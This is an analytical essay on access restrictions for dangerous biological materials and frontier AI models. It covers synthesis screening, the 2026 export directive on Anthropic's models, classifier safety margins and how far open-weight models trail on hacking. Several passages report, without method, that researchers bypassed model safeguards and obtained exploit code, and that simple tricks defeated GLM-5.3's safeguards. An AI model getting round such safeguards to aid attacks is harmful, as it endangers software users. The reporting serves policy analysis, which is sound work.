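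If the Justice Department is right that Bruce Ivins carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks, the attacker was an approved user with a legitimate reason to handle anthrax. A court-ordered panel later found that Ivins's psychiatric history should have disqualified him when he joined the laboratory in 1980. He left that history off his yearly medical forms. He did name a psychiatrist he had seen before he was hired, but investigators never interviewed her or read her records. The Army granted him a security clearance in September 2004, three years after the attacks, and didn't withdraw his access to the strain used in them until November 2007, after the FBI raided his house, according to CBS News' *Panel*.

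The case doesn't prove that vetting insiders is hopeless, because the vetting was poor and predated the FBI's current check. But that check might not have stopped him either, because seeing a psychiatrist doesn't put anyone in an excluded group. An initial check also can't detect someone who turns malicious years later. If only one approved person in 10,000 did so each decade, a programme with about 8,900 people would still have roughly one such insider per decade.

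Wider security was poor too. The Sandia team found that Fort Detrick's personnel database omitted 213 of the laboratory's employees and included 80 who had left. Some new staff handled dangerous germs before their background checks were complete. Investigators had to rule out as many as 419 people who might have had access to Ivins's anthrax or samples he had shared.

The Army has since introduced regular medical, psychological and behavioural screening for staff who enter the high-containment area. Such monitoring also relies on colleagues, and many of Ivins's colleagues saw his condition deteriorate in his last months at work but didn't report it. Training and better norms might make people more likely to report such changes, which a records check can't do.

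### Reviewing experiments before they start

Approved scientists can also cause harm by running an experiment that nobody should do, so in *dual-use research review*, institutions and funders examine the project as well as the person. They are mainly concerned with *gain-of-function* research that makes a pathogen more dangerous, for instance by helping it spread more easily or resist treatment.

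The US government issued policies on dual-use biological research in 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which directed the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*). The government released the replacement on 28 July 2026, almost eleven months late (NIH, *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026).

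The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and for life sciences research in countries of concern. Research that might turn out to be dangerous goes through several stages:

1. The lead scientist decides whether the project could produce one of seven outcomes, such as a pathogen that evades a vaccine, and confirms the answer in writing.
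2. If it could, the scientist and a panel of at least five experts at the institution weigh the risks against the benefits. They must also plan how to keep the project from becoming dangerous.
3. An independent national body reviews the plan, normally within 90 days, and makes a recommendation to the funding agency.
4. The institution checks at least once a year that the scientist is following the plan. If the work may have become dangerous, the scientist must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours.

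A scientist or institution that breaks the rules can lose current federal funding and become ineligible for new funding for up to five years. Institutions must also train researchers every year.

The first stage is the weakest, because it depends on scientists recognising a danger in their own work and admitting it. Each year, the national body may audit up to a quarter of the answers that report no danger. Those audits could provide the first good measure of how often researchers miss or conceal a danger.

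The policy has produced no results yet. Funding agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue detailed guidance, and the suspension of federally funded research that might be dangerous continues until the new system is running. The policy binds only institutions that take federal money for life sciences, though it "strongly encourages" others to follow equivalent procedures.

Work done entirely on a computer remains largely exempt. A scientist may use AI to design a new pathogen if no foreign entity of concern is involved, but needs a review before using federal money to make it. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the policy does not ban AI in hazardous projects.

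### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Many biologists order custom DNA online, and some now print it in their own laboratory with benchtop machines. In *synthesis screening*, the company selling the DNA verifies who is buying (a know-your-customer check) and uses software to compare the requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. If the software finds a match, staff consider whether the customer has a good reason to want the sequence. A vaccine laboratory might have one, but an individual with no laboratory probably wouldn't.

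These checks cover a gap in the Select Agent Program. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* explains that the program restricts complete viral genomes but leaves many shorter sequences of concern outside its rules. For years companies decided for themselves whether to screen. A 2024 federal framework pushed grant recipients towards companies that did, but relied on those companies' own statements that they were screening.

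On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced that framework. By October 2027, anyone spending federal life sciences funding on synthetic DNA must buy it from a certified supplier. Suppliers must screen orders above a minimum length, verify customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* adds that the standards agency NIST will test suppliers and their screening software, and that new benchtop DNA synthesisers must not run any job the software hasn't authorised.

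Independent tests matter because voluntary screening has performed badly. In 2023 a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) led by Kevin Esvelt placed test orders with 38 suppliers for material that screening is supposed to catch, and 36 sent it. The test covered one set of orders and doesn't measure how often suppliers would serve an actual attacker, but it strongly suggests that screening was not a reliable barrier.

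Esvelt welcomes the new policy, although he finds some of its wording vague and would like suppliers to screen all their customers. Drew Endy of Stanford calls mandatory verification real progress but doubts that NIST will get enough money to do the work in time. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that the policy doesn't cover benchtop machines already in use. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) summarises all three assessments from reporting in *Science*.

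The rule doesn't cover purchases made with private money. A company that sells only to privately funded customers has little reason to pay for screening, and NTI wants Congress to extend the screening requirement to every supplier. Gronvall also worries that the policy applies only in the United States. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) is more optimistic, because foreign suppliers that want American customers may adopt the same standards.

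*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) proposes that by 2030 more than 80% of suppliers should screen orders and customers, and 90% should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the 90% applies to the suppliers that screen, and both targets are only just met, a supplier chosen at random would have a 72% chance of stopping a dangerous order. Someone who approached three such suppliers would have a 63% chance of obtaining the material from at least one, but a 98% chance of triggering at least one alarm. Reporting suspicious orders may therefore do more good than refusing them, if the authorities act quickly.

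Monrad and colleagues also want companies and governments to limit what they publish so that malicious buyers can't tell which suppliers are lax. British police created similar uncertainty with their fake websites offering denial-of-service attacks. Withholding information about suppliers also makes it harder for the public to check how well each one performs.

### Asilomar, codes of conduct and education

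The best-known example of scientists restraining themselves began in 1974, when Paul Berg and other leading biologists asked colleagues to pause certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. In February 1975, about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with guidelines that called for stronger containment for riskier experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its grants.

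Scientists seem to have respected the pause even though there was no penalty for breaking it. But the field was small, its members knew one another, and they expected their caution to be temporary. The meeting also covered accidents and deliberately excluded biological weapons. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that norms can influence well-meaning experts, but it provides almost no evidence about malicious ones. Even so, the voluntary norm became a condition of funding within about a year.

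Modern codes of conduct are broader than earlier ones but have weaker enforcement. In 2021 Tianjin University, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and an international network of science academies published the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, a set of ten principles on matters such as respecting the law, managing risks, educating researchers and communicating results responsibly. Institutions can use the guidelines to write their own codes but are not required to.

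The Uehiro Centre's *Should bio scientists think about bio weapons* (2010) argues for changing norms. Effective biosecurity is difficult or impossible without scientists' cooperation, because they often understand the risks of their work better than any regulator. Norms have changed before. After the discovery of nuclear fission, physicists became much more secretive about their results, perhaps too secretive.

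A code can't influence people who have never heard of it. When Army auditors visited Fort Detrick's three laboratories in 2002, they found that staff at two didn't know about a 22-year-old regulation on hazardous biological material, and staff at the third ignored it as outdated. In a 2009 survey by the US National Research Council and the American Association for the Advancement of Science, about 15% of the life scientists who replied said that worries about misuse had led them to change their work. Most of those invited didn't reply, and those who did were probably more interested in the subject than average.

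No published trial appears to have tested whether a code of conduct or a course changes what biologists do. The phishing trials are a reason for caution, because training improved knowledge much more than behaviour. But biologists face dual-use decisions less often than people face phishing emails, and have more time to think, which may make a lesson easier to apply.

The new US policy creates an opportunity to test whether compulsory training helps researchers recognise dangerous proposals. An institution could randomly choose which researchers take the training first, then give everyone the same sample proposals and record how many dangerous ones each group identifies. This would test researchers' judgement on realistic cases, but not their honesty when their own grants are at stake.

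### AI tools and novices in the laboratory

Proposals to manage access to biological AI tools, such as the one by Feldman and colleagues, borrow heavily from these older controls. The protection these proposals would offer depends on how much the tools help a malicious user, who would still need materials, equipment and practical skill.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this for chatbots in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience up to 39 four-hour sessions to complete tasks that model how to make a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was one that laboratories commonly use to deliver genes. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off.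 The other 76 had the internet without AI.

Only four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference that chance could easily explain. The models often gave wrong sequences or recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The AI group did make more progress along the way. It had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and it succeeded in growing cells about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, but the 95% range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which fits a small disadvantage as well as a large benefit. Because so few people finished, the trial was likely to detect an effect on the main outcome only if AI roughly tripled the completion rate.

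Taken at face value, the trial suggests that blocking novices' questions in mid-2025 would have prevented few of them from succeeding. But a modest effect can justify a restriction if the potential harm is large enough. If novices had a 1% chance of causing an epidemic over some period, multiplying that chance by 1.4 would add 0.4 percentage points, which might be worth preventing even if the restriction had serious drawbacks.

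The models are also more than a year old. If newer ones make fewer mistakes with sequences and materials, they would remove one obstacle that held the AI group back. The trial also did not measure how much AI helps trained biologists, who already have the practical skills, or how much specialised design tools help anyone. A company deciding who can use its current model should therefore test that model rather than rely on this result.

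The experiment also gave every participant a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials. A malicious novice would first have to obtain both, and controls on pathogens and synthetic DNA are meant to prevent that. So the trial measured how much AI helps someone who has got past those controls, and most participants still failed.

### What carries over to AI

Pathogens and laboratories are easier to guard than software because they have a physical location. In 2024 the Select Agent Program carried out 196 inspections for 230 registered organisations. Inspectors can check the locks, the freezers and the list of people allowed in. A model on a company's own servers also has an owner and a location, so a regulator could inspect its security in much the same way, but nobody could inspect every copy of an open-weight model.

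Living material, like software, can be copied, so a thief can take some and leave the original in place. The absence of reported thefts from laboratories is therefore little reassurance for AI companies, which may not notice that someone has copied a model's weights. But monitoring people after approving them should work better for hosted AI models than it did at Fort Detrick, because an AI company can record every request that passes through its servers, while a laboratory can't record everything the people inside think or do.

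The Select Agent Program is also small, covering about 9,000 people, because few scientists need anthrax or Ebola. Those who do can usually wait months for permission. Access controls could work on a similar scale for specialised biological design tools, but not for a general-purpose chatbot.

Synthesis screening may be the most useful of these controls as AI improves, because it applies whichever model the buyer used and whether or not the model's maker knew about it. Screening must keep up with AI-designed sequences, so NTI wants NIST to test screening software against them. Gronvall argues that screening is only one of many necessary measures and wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) likewise combines prevention with detecting outbreaks, tracing their source and responding to them.

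Cyberattacks have no equivalent of a DNA order that a supplier could screen. Someone who uses AI to write an exploit can launch it from an ordinary computer. Controls on hacking tools therefore have to rely much more on the model itself and on repairing vulnerable software before an attacker reaches it.

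## What restriction costs lawful users, and who decides

When a company hosts its own AI model, a restriction on that model can cut off every customer at once, including people nobody suspects of wrongdoing. This happened in June 2026, when the US government tried to restrict two AI models by nationality.

### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. It made Fable 5 available to the general public with strong safeguards, and gave only members of Project Glasswing access to Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, for defensive work.

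At 5:21pm Washington time that Friday, Anthropic received a government export control directive barring all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. The law firm HSF Kramer says the Commerce Department gave the company 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, Americans included. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

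The directive didn't explain the security concern in any detail. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who got around Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic tested weaker models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

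Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but more than 50 security leaders also asked the government to lift the restrictions, according to Virginia Business' *Cyber leaders urge US to lift curbs on Anthropic’s security models* (2026). Their open letter argued that the Mythos models are good at finding flaws but not uniquely so, PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos* reports.

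The order had defenders too. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, called Anthropic reckless for releasing Fable 5, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026). When officials hear that someone has bypassed a public model's safeguards, they can't immediately tell how much further the bypass goes. The directive cited the risk of use by foreign military intelligence, and Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported offensive abilities give that concern a factual basis. A short emergency pause is defensible on those grounds.

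Nationality was a poor criterion, though, because a bypass works just as well for an American as for a foreigner. A foreign intelligence service could open accounts under false names, as Chinese AI companies had already done by the thousand, while a Canadian programmer who signed up honestly would lose access.

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. More than 100 US institutions regained access, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. Customers did not regain Fable 5 until 1 July, the day after the government lifted the controls.

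The government restricted the models by nationality, then lifted the restriction after Anthropic made changes. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* notes that it was unclear what Anthropic had changed, particularly about foreigners' access. The main change Anthropic has described is a new safety classifier, which treats Americans and foreigners alike.

### Why harmless requests get blocked on purpose

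Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into three groups: clearly benign, clearly harmful (such as building a chain of exploits), and ambiguous (such as searching for vulnerabilities, which could help either a defender or an attacker). Fable 5's classifiers block the harmful and ambiguous requests. They also block some probably benign requests as what Anthropic calls a "safety margin".

The margin catches harmful requests that look milder than they are. It also limits what a minor bypass achieves, because someone who fools the classifier slightly can get answers from inside the margin, which are probably harmless, but not the dangerous ones. Anthropic says the Amazon researchers found a minor bypass of this kind.

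Widening the margin increasingly burdens lawful users. As an invented example, suppose a model receives a million requests, 100 of them harmful.

| What the classifier blocks | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Extra harmless requests blocked per extra harmful one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only clearly harmful requests | 70 | 200 | 3 |
| Ambiguous requests too | 95 | 3,000 | 112 |
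| A safety margin as well | 99 | 15,000 | 3,000 |

The last step stops four more harmful requests and blocks 12,000 more harmless ones. If each block wastes a minute of a user's time, users lose 50 hours for each harmful request stopped. That loss is justified if the request would have led to an attack on a hospital, but not if the attacker can get the same answer from another model.

Anthropic gave Fable 5 a much larger safety margin than any earlier model, knowing this would frustrate people, and many users complained that the safeguards were too broad. The classifier it added after the June order blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. It also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic gives no figure for the increase.

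When Fable 5 blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead, so the user loses only the difference between the two models. But Opus 4.8 could also find the same flaws and write the same demonstration. Unless its own safeguards stop it, the new classifier mostly moves this work to a weaker model. The reported technique alone is therefore weak justification for the extra false rejections, though a classifier trained on one bypass may also stop related bypasses that give access to more capabilities.

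### Waiting and exclusion

Lawful users may also have to wait for access. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, Axios reported in June. The European Union negotiated for weeks, received an offer of access in early June and lost it days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Even verification programmes that publish target review times can take two weeks or more to review applications for their stronger tiers.

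OpenAI's customers also had to wait for GPT-5.6. On 26 June the company limited the model to a small group of partners at the government's request, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers* (2026). The administration approved a broad launch about 12 days later.

Delaying access does little damage if nobody outside the approved group can find the same flaws, but much more if attackers already have an equally capable model, perhaps from another developer, while most defenders are still waiting. Attackers also benefit if approved organisations don't use the model they have access to. Several senior US federal technology officials were frustrated that the White House had given them no guidance on adopting Mythos, according to a Nextgov/FCW report summarised by ThreatBeat (2026).

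Small organisations are at a disadvantage because they have fewer certificates, fewer staff to fill in applications and no lobbyists. An executive order in June acknowledged this by directing agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including frontier models where appropriate. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing budgets, so it is unclear how the government will pay for the help.

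Foreign defenders fared worse than American ones. Only American organisations regained Mythos 5 on 26 June, according to Chatham House. Anthropic has since resumed its plan to extend Mythos to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, but the Commerce Department can still withdraw access, as Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports.

Excluding allies also hurts Americans. Companies around the world run much of the same software, so when a German or Canadian engineer finds a flaw, the repair protects everyone who uses it. Chatham House says that shutting out foreign AI safety institutes weakens the evidence available for handling a shared crisis. In *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, Kerry (2026) argues that the June order also damaged the administration's plan to sell American AI abroad. HSF Kramer advises businesses to plan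 for the sudden loss of models they depend on.

### What users give up to prove who they are

If Anthropic had been able to check nationality in June, it could have kept serving Americans, but only by checking all its users. The loss of privacy from such a check falls mostly on the people it admits. Photo ID wouldn't always be enough, since an ordinary US driving licence doesn't prove citizenship and many Americans have no passport.

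Anthropic's identity checks already collect sensitive data. Depending on the method, the company can store a scan of a government ID, a photo or video of the user, and "facial geometry templates", according to Techzine. Users can't replace stolen facial data the way they can a stolen password. Gizmodo quotes Anthropic's assurance that the contractor Persona may use the data only to support verification and prevent fraud, and must delete it on schedule. Users have to trust both companies to keep these contractual promises.

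Illinois fines companies $1,000 to $5,000 per violation for collecting face data without proper consent, and Facebook paid $650 million in 2021 to settle a case under that law, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*. At one violation per user, a company that mishandled consent for 10,000 users could owe $10 million to $50 million, which gives it a strong reason to collect less face data.

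PPC Land reports that Anthropic published its revised privacy policy on 8 June, four days before the June order arrived. The dates don't support HSF Kramer's guess that Anthropic changed the policy to comply with the order. An Anthropic engineer also said the two were unrelated, and the new checks apply only to consumer accounts.

Business customers also lose privacy, because Anthropic keeps data from Fable 5 for 30 days to study attempts to bypass the safeguards. Anthropic admits that the policy "carries real costs for us with customers". A law firm or hospital may have promised its clients that no outside company will store their files. It would then have to break the promise, negotiate an exemption or use a different model.

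### Companies, the government and the trusted-partner list

Until the summer of 2026, AI companies mostly decided for themselves who got their strongest models. They know the most about what the models can do and can act quickly, but they also sell the models. Axios describes selective access as a way to make money from frightening hacking abilities while keeping them away from attackers. By vetting security firms, companies that nobody elected choose which firms will have the best tools.

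Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June, gave the government a larger part. It set up a process with three main elements:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test to decide which models have strong enough cyber abilities to count as "covered frontier models".
2. Developers can volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model.
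3. The government and the developer together choose those trusted partners.

The order states that this part of it does not authorise a mandatory licence for new models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used other means to impose such a licence on Anthropic's new models. By 18 July, Constantin (2026) was reporting in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the administration dictated which companies could get new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

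The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the process is voluntary in name only, because developers have seen what happened to Anthropic. The think tank, a frequent critic of the administration, accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model and that the June action may have been legitimate. It worries most about favouritism. Without public rules, a president could approve one party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election and secretly refuse the other's, though the think tank doesn't claim that this has happened.

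OpenAI went along with the limits on GPT-5.6, but said it didn't "believe this kind of government access process should become the long-term default", according to RANE (2026).

The administration finished its framework in August and kept it private. Only a select group of companies would know the details, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) adds that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview, and that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wants the government to publish the framework. It was still secret in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) lists what outsiders couldn't tell, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers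 from sharing models with foreign governments.

The government has some reason to keep the NSA's test secret, because publishing it could show attackers which abilities the government fears most and help developers train models to score just below the threshold. But this doesn't explain why it would also hide the qualifications for trusted partners. *Policy Pulse* (2026) notes that the government didn't publish the list of organisations it approved on 26 June either. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* says membership may be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". A water company that wants to join can't tell whether it lacks a security certificate or political connections.

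### A lawsuit that ended too soon

Legion LegalTech, an American company, was building Fable 5 into software that drafts and manages legal cases. It employs developers in Canada, and TechRadar's *'Way out of line': The US government is being sued* reports that the company lost access to the model when the restrictions took effect. On 23 June Legion sued the government in Washington, claiming "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

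Legion had a serious legal argument. The directive treated remote use of a model as an export, but the Commerce Department had said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export. Mayer Brown reports that these opinions remained on the department's website. The Remote Access Security Act, then before Congress, suggests that at least some members thought the department lacked power over remote access. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says that private letters telling one company it needs a licence are not new, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

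Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* explains that Legion dropped the case once access returned, so no court decided the question. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". An order that lasts 18 days can do real damage to a small company and still end before a judge rules on it. Anthropic, which had more money for a legal fight, chose to negotiate.

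On 18 June, four House members from both parties sent Lutnick 12 questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether other public models had the same abilities, whether the department had tested them all against one standard, and who would decide when to restore access. Five Democratic senators later complained of an "unpredictable approach", according to Fortune (2026).

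### Someone has to choose

A dangerous model needs a gatekeeper. A company that releases such a model to everybody has made the choice for everybody, including the people an attacker will harm. Companies and officials are both open to objection as gatekeepers, because companies are selling the model and officials could grant access as a political favour. It is more useful to ask what rules the gatekeeper should have to follow than who it should be.

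The critics mostly want similar things. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA sets the standard for covered models and also decides which ones meet it. It recommends that independent research centres that already work for the Defense Department assess the standards. It also recommends that NIST, the standards agency, publish criteria for trusted partners based on what those partners do. The assessment would add time and expense, though the centres already have cleared staff and secure facilities. The Center for American Progress asks for mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a law that makes the process "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

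The technical facts need to be judged on a common scale. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft one that would score each bypass on four points: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. The June bypass would score low on the first point if Anthropic's tests are right. A government with such a scale could have asked for those tests before it acted, or within a few days of a temporary order. People who don't sell models would need to contribute to the scale, since companies have a reason to score their own failures low.

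Published criteria and appeals would answer much of the objection to secret lists. The water company would know what to fix, and a refused applicant could show that a rival with the same record was given access. Anthropic's verification programme already publishes its requirements, but rejected applicants can only reapply to Anthropic, not appeal to an independent body.

Appeals would reduce the other costs less. They take time, so they don't help an engineer whose request the classifier has just blocked. They may also require applicants to hand over more personal data. Malicious applicants can read published criteria too, which is a reason to ask for evidence that is hard to fake, such as a confirmed history of reporting flaws.

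### What shaping use costs

The main drawback of training is the working time it takes. If the yearly security course at UC San Diego Health takes an hour, the 19,789 employees in the phishing trial there together spent about as many hours on it as 11 people work in a year, with no visible benefit.

Training every user can place a larger total burden on lawful users than restricting access does. If a million people each take an hour's training, they spend a million hours. A check that wrongly refuses 1% of them shuts out 10,000 people, so the training is the larger burden unless each refused person loses the equivalent of more than 100 hours. But refusals concentrate the burden on fewer people. Nobody loses more than an hour to the training, while Legion said that losing access threatened its existence.

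Fatigue is mainly a problem for warnings, which interrupt people much more often than lessons do. If about two in three warnings are false alarms, as in the earlier example of a filter for confidential text, employees will start clicking past all of them.

Shaping use can also shift blame onto users. If an employee leaks a file, the employer can use training attendance records to argue that the employee knew not to. That is unfair if the training barely changes behaviour, as the phishing trials suggest, and it gives people another reason to hide their mistakes. Blocking uploads of personal information, as the agency behind the New South Wales breach now does, depends less on employees remembering their training.

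## How long restriction can hold, and what to do when it ends

A restriction burdens lawful users for as long as it lasts, but it stops benefiting everyone else once attackers can get a comparable model without permission, usually because another developer has published one.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Researchers measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones by taking a new open-weight model, finding the earliest closed model that scored as well, and counting the time between the two releases. For example, the Chinese lab Zhipu, also called Z.ai, released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 in June 2026. It does about as well on short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, so its lag on those tasks is four months.

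Open-weight models lagged by an average of four months in general ability between January and May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. On 3 December, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

Two recent studies measured the hacking skills of open-weight models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested DeepSeek V4-Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 in the summer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* assessed Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, in October.

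| Source | Ability | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Average since January | 4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo | 6 months |
| AISI, summer 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The October figure doesn't show that open-weight models have fallen further behind, because Barry and AISI used different tests. AISI's own comparison over time found a lag of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025, so the gap seems to be shrinking.

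AISI gave the models 70 short tasks and also ran them against simulated company networks, one of which takes 32 steps to break into, or about 20 hours' work for a human expert. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on the short tasks and almost seven on this network, which suggests that open-weight models are weaker at long attacks. The networks had no staff defending them, though, so none of these results shows how a model would do against a well-defended company.

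Open-weight models are also cheaper. AISI estimates that a long attempt on a network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far.

Averages hide large differences between models. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, describes a British and American test from July in which Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and the top US models averaged 76.2%. A company deciding how long to restrict a model needs to know the lag for the skill it is worried about.

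### Has anyone caught up with Mythos?

Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability should have been unusually hard for other models to match. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 hacking benchmarks into one index and put the model about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of the benchmarks test how well a model exploits a flaw that someone has already described, so it was less clear how much better Mythos Preview was at finding new flaws.

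An open-weight model that stayed four to seven months behind the old trend would have matched Mythos Preview 11 to 14 months after its April launch, between March and June 2027. Anthropic made a similar forecast in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), where it expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months.

A serious challenger appeared much sooner. On 14 August, Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 and warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting flaws. The company said it would therefore hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Even a company that publishes its models thought a short delay worthwhile.

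At the end of September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, wrote that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". In their simulated tests, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time and never worked on safeguarded Claude models. They published this through Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu, but the two models' results do look close. In *GLM-5.3*, Blanco (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference that chance could easily produce.

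Barry's index rates GLM-5.3 less favorably. A lag of six to seven months from its August release puts it level with models from January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. GLM-5.3 probably nearly equals Mythos Preview at some kinds of exploit and trails it at other tasks. In that case, restricting access to Mythos Preview delayed the wider availability of some skills by a little under five months and may still be delaying that of others. Kimi K3.1 Pro may shorten that delay, since its maker's early results suggested it could be better than GLM-5.3 at this kind of work.

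By 6 October, more than a month after Zhipu published the weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Blanco reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. It does somewhat, but someone who runs a model on their own computer leaves no record with its maker, and victims can take months to notice a break-in.

### What Project Glasswing did with the time

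Anthropic used the delay to give defenders a head start. About 50 organisations joined Project Glasswing in April, and in June Anthropic announced roughly 150 more. By then the original partners had found over 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity.

CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing* reports that Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in a previous version with an older Anthropic model.

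Restricted access doesn't fully explain the flaws Project Glasswing found. The project included up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models, and Epoch AI says earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had reportedly already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. Outsiders also got into the model on the day of the announcement, so the head start was less exclusive than Anthropic intended.

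Two hundred partners is a small number compared with the hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers that Anthropic thinks will need such tools. But many of the partners make software that others rely on, so one fix can protect many people.

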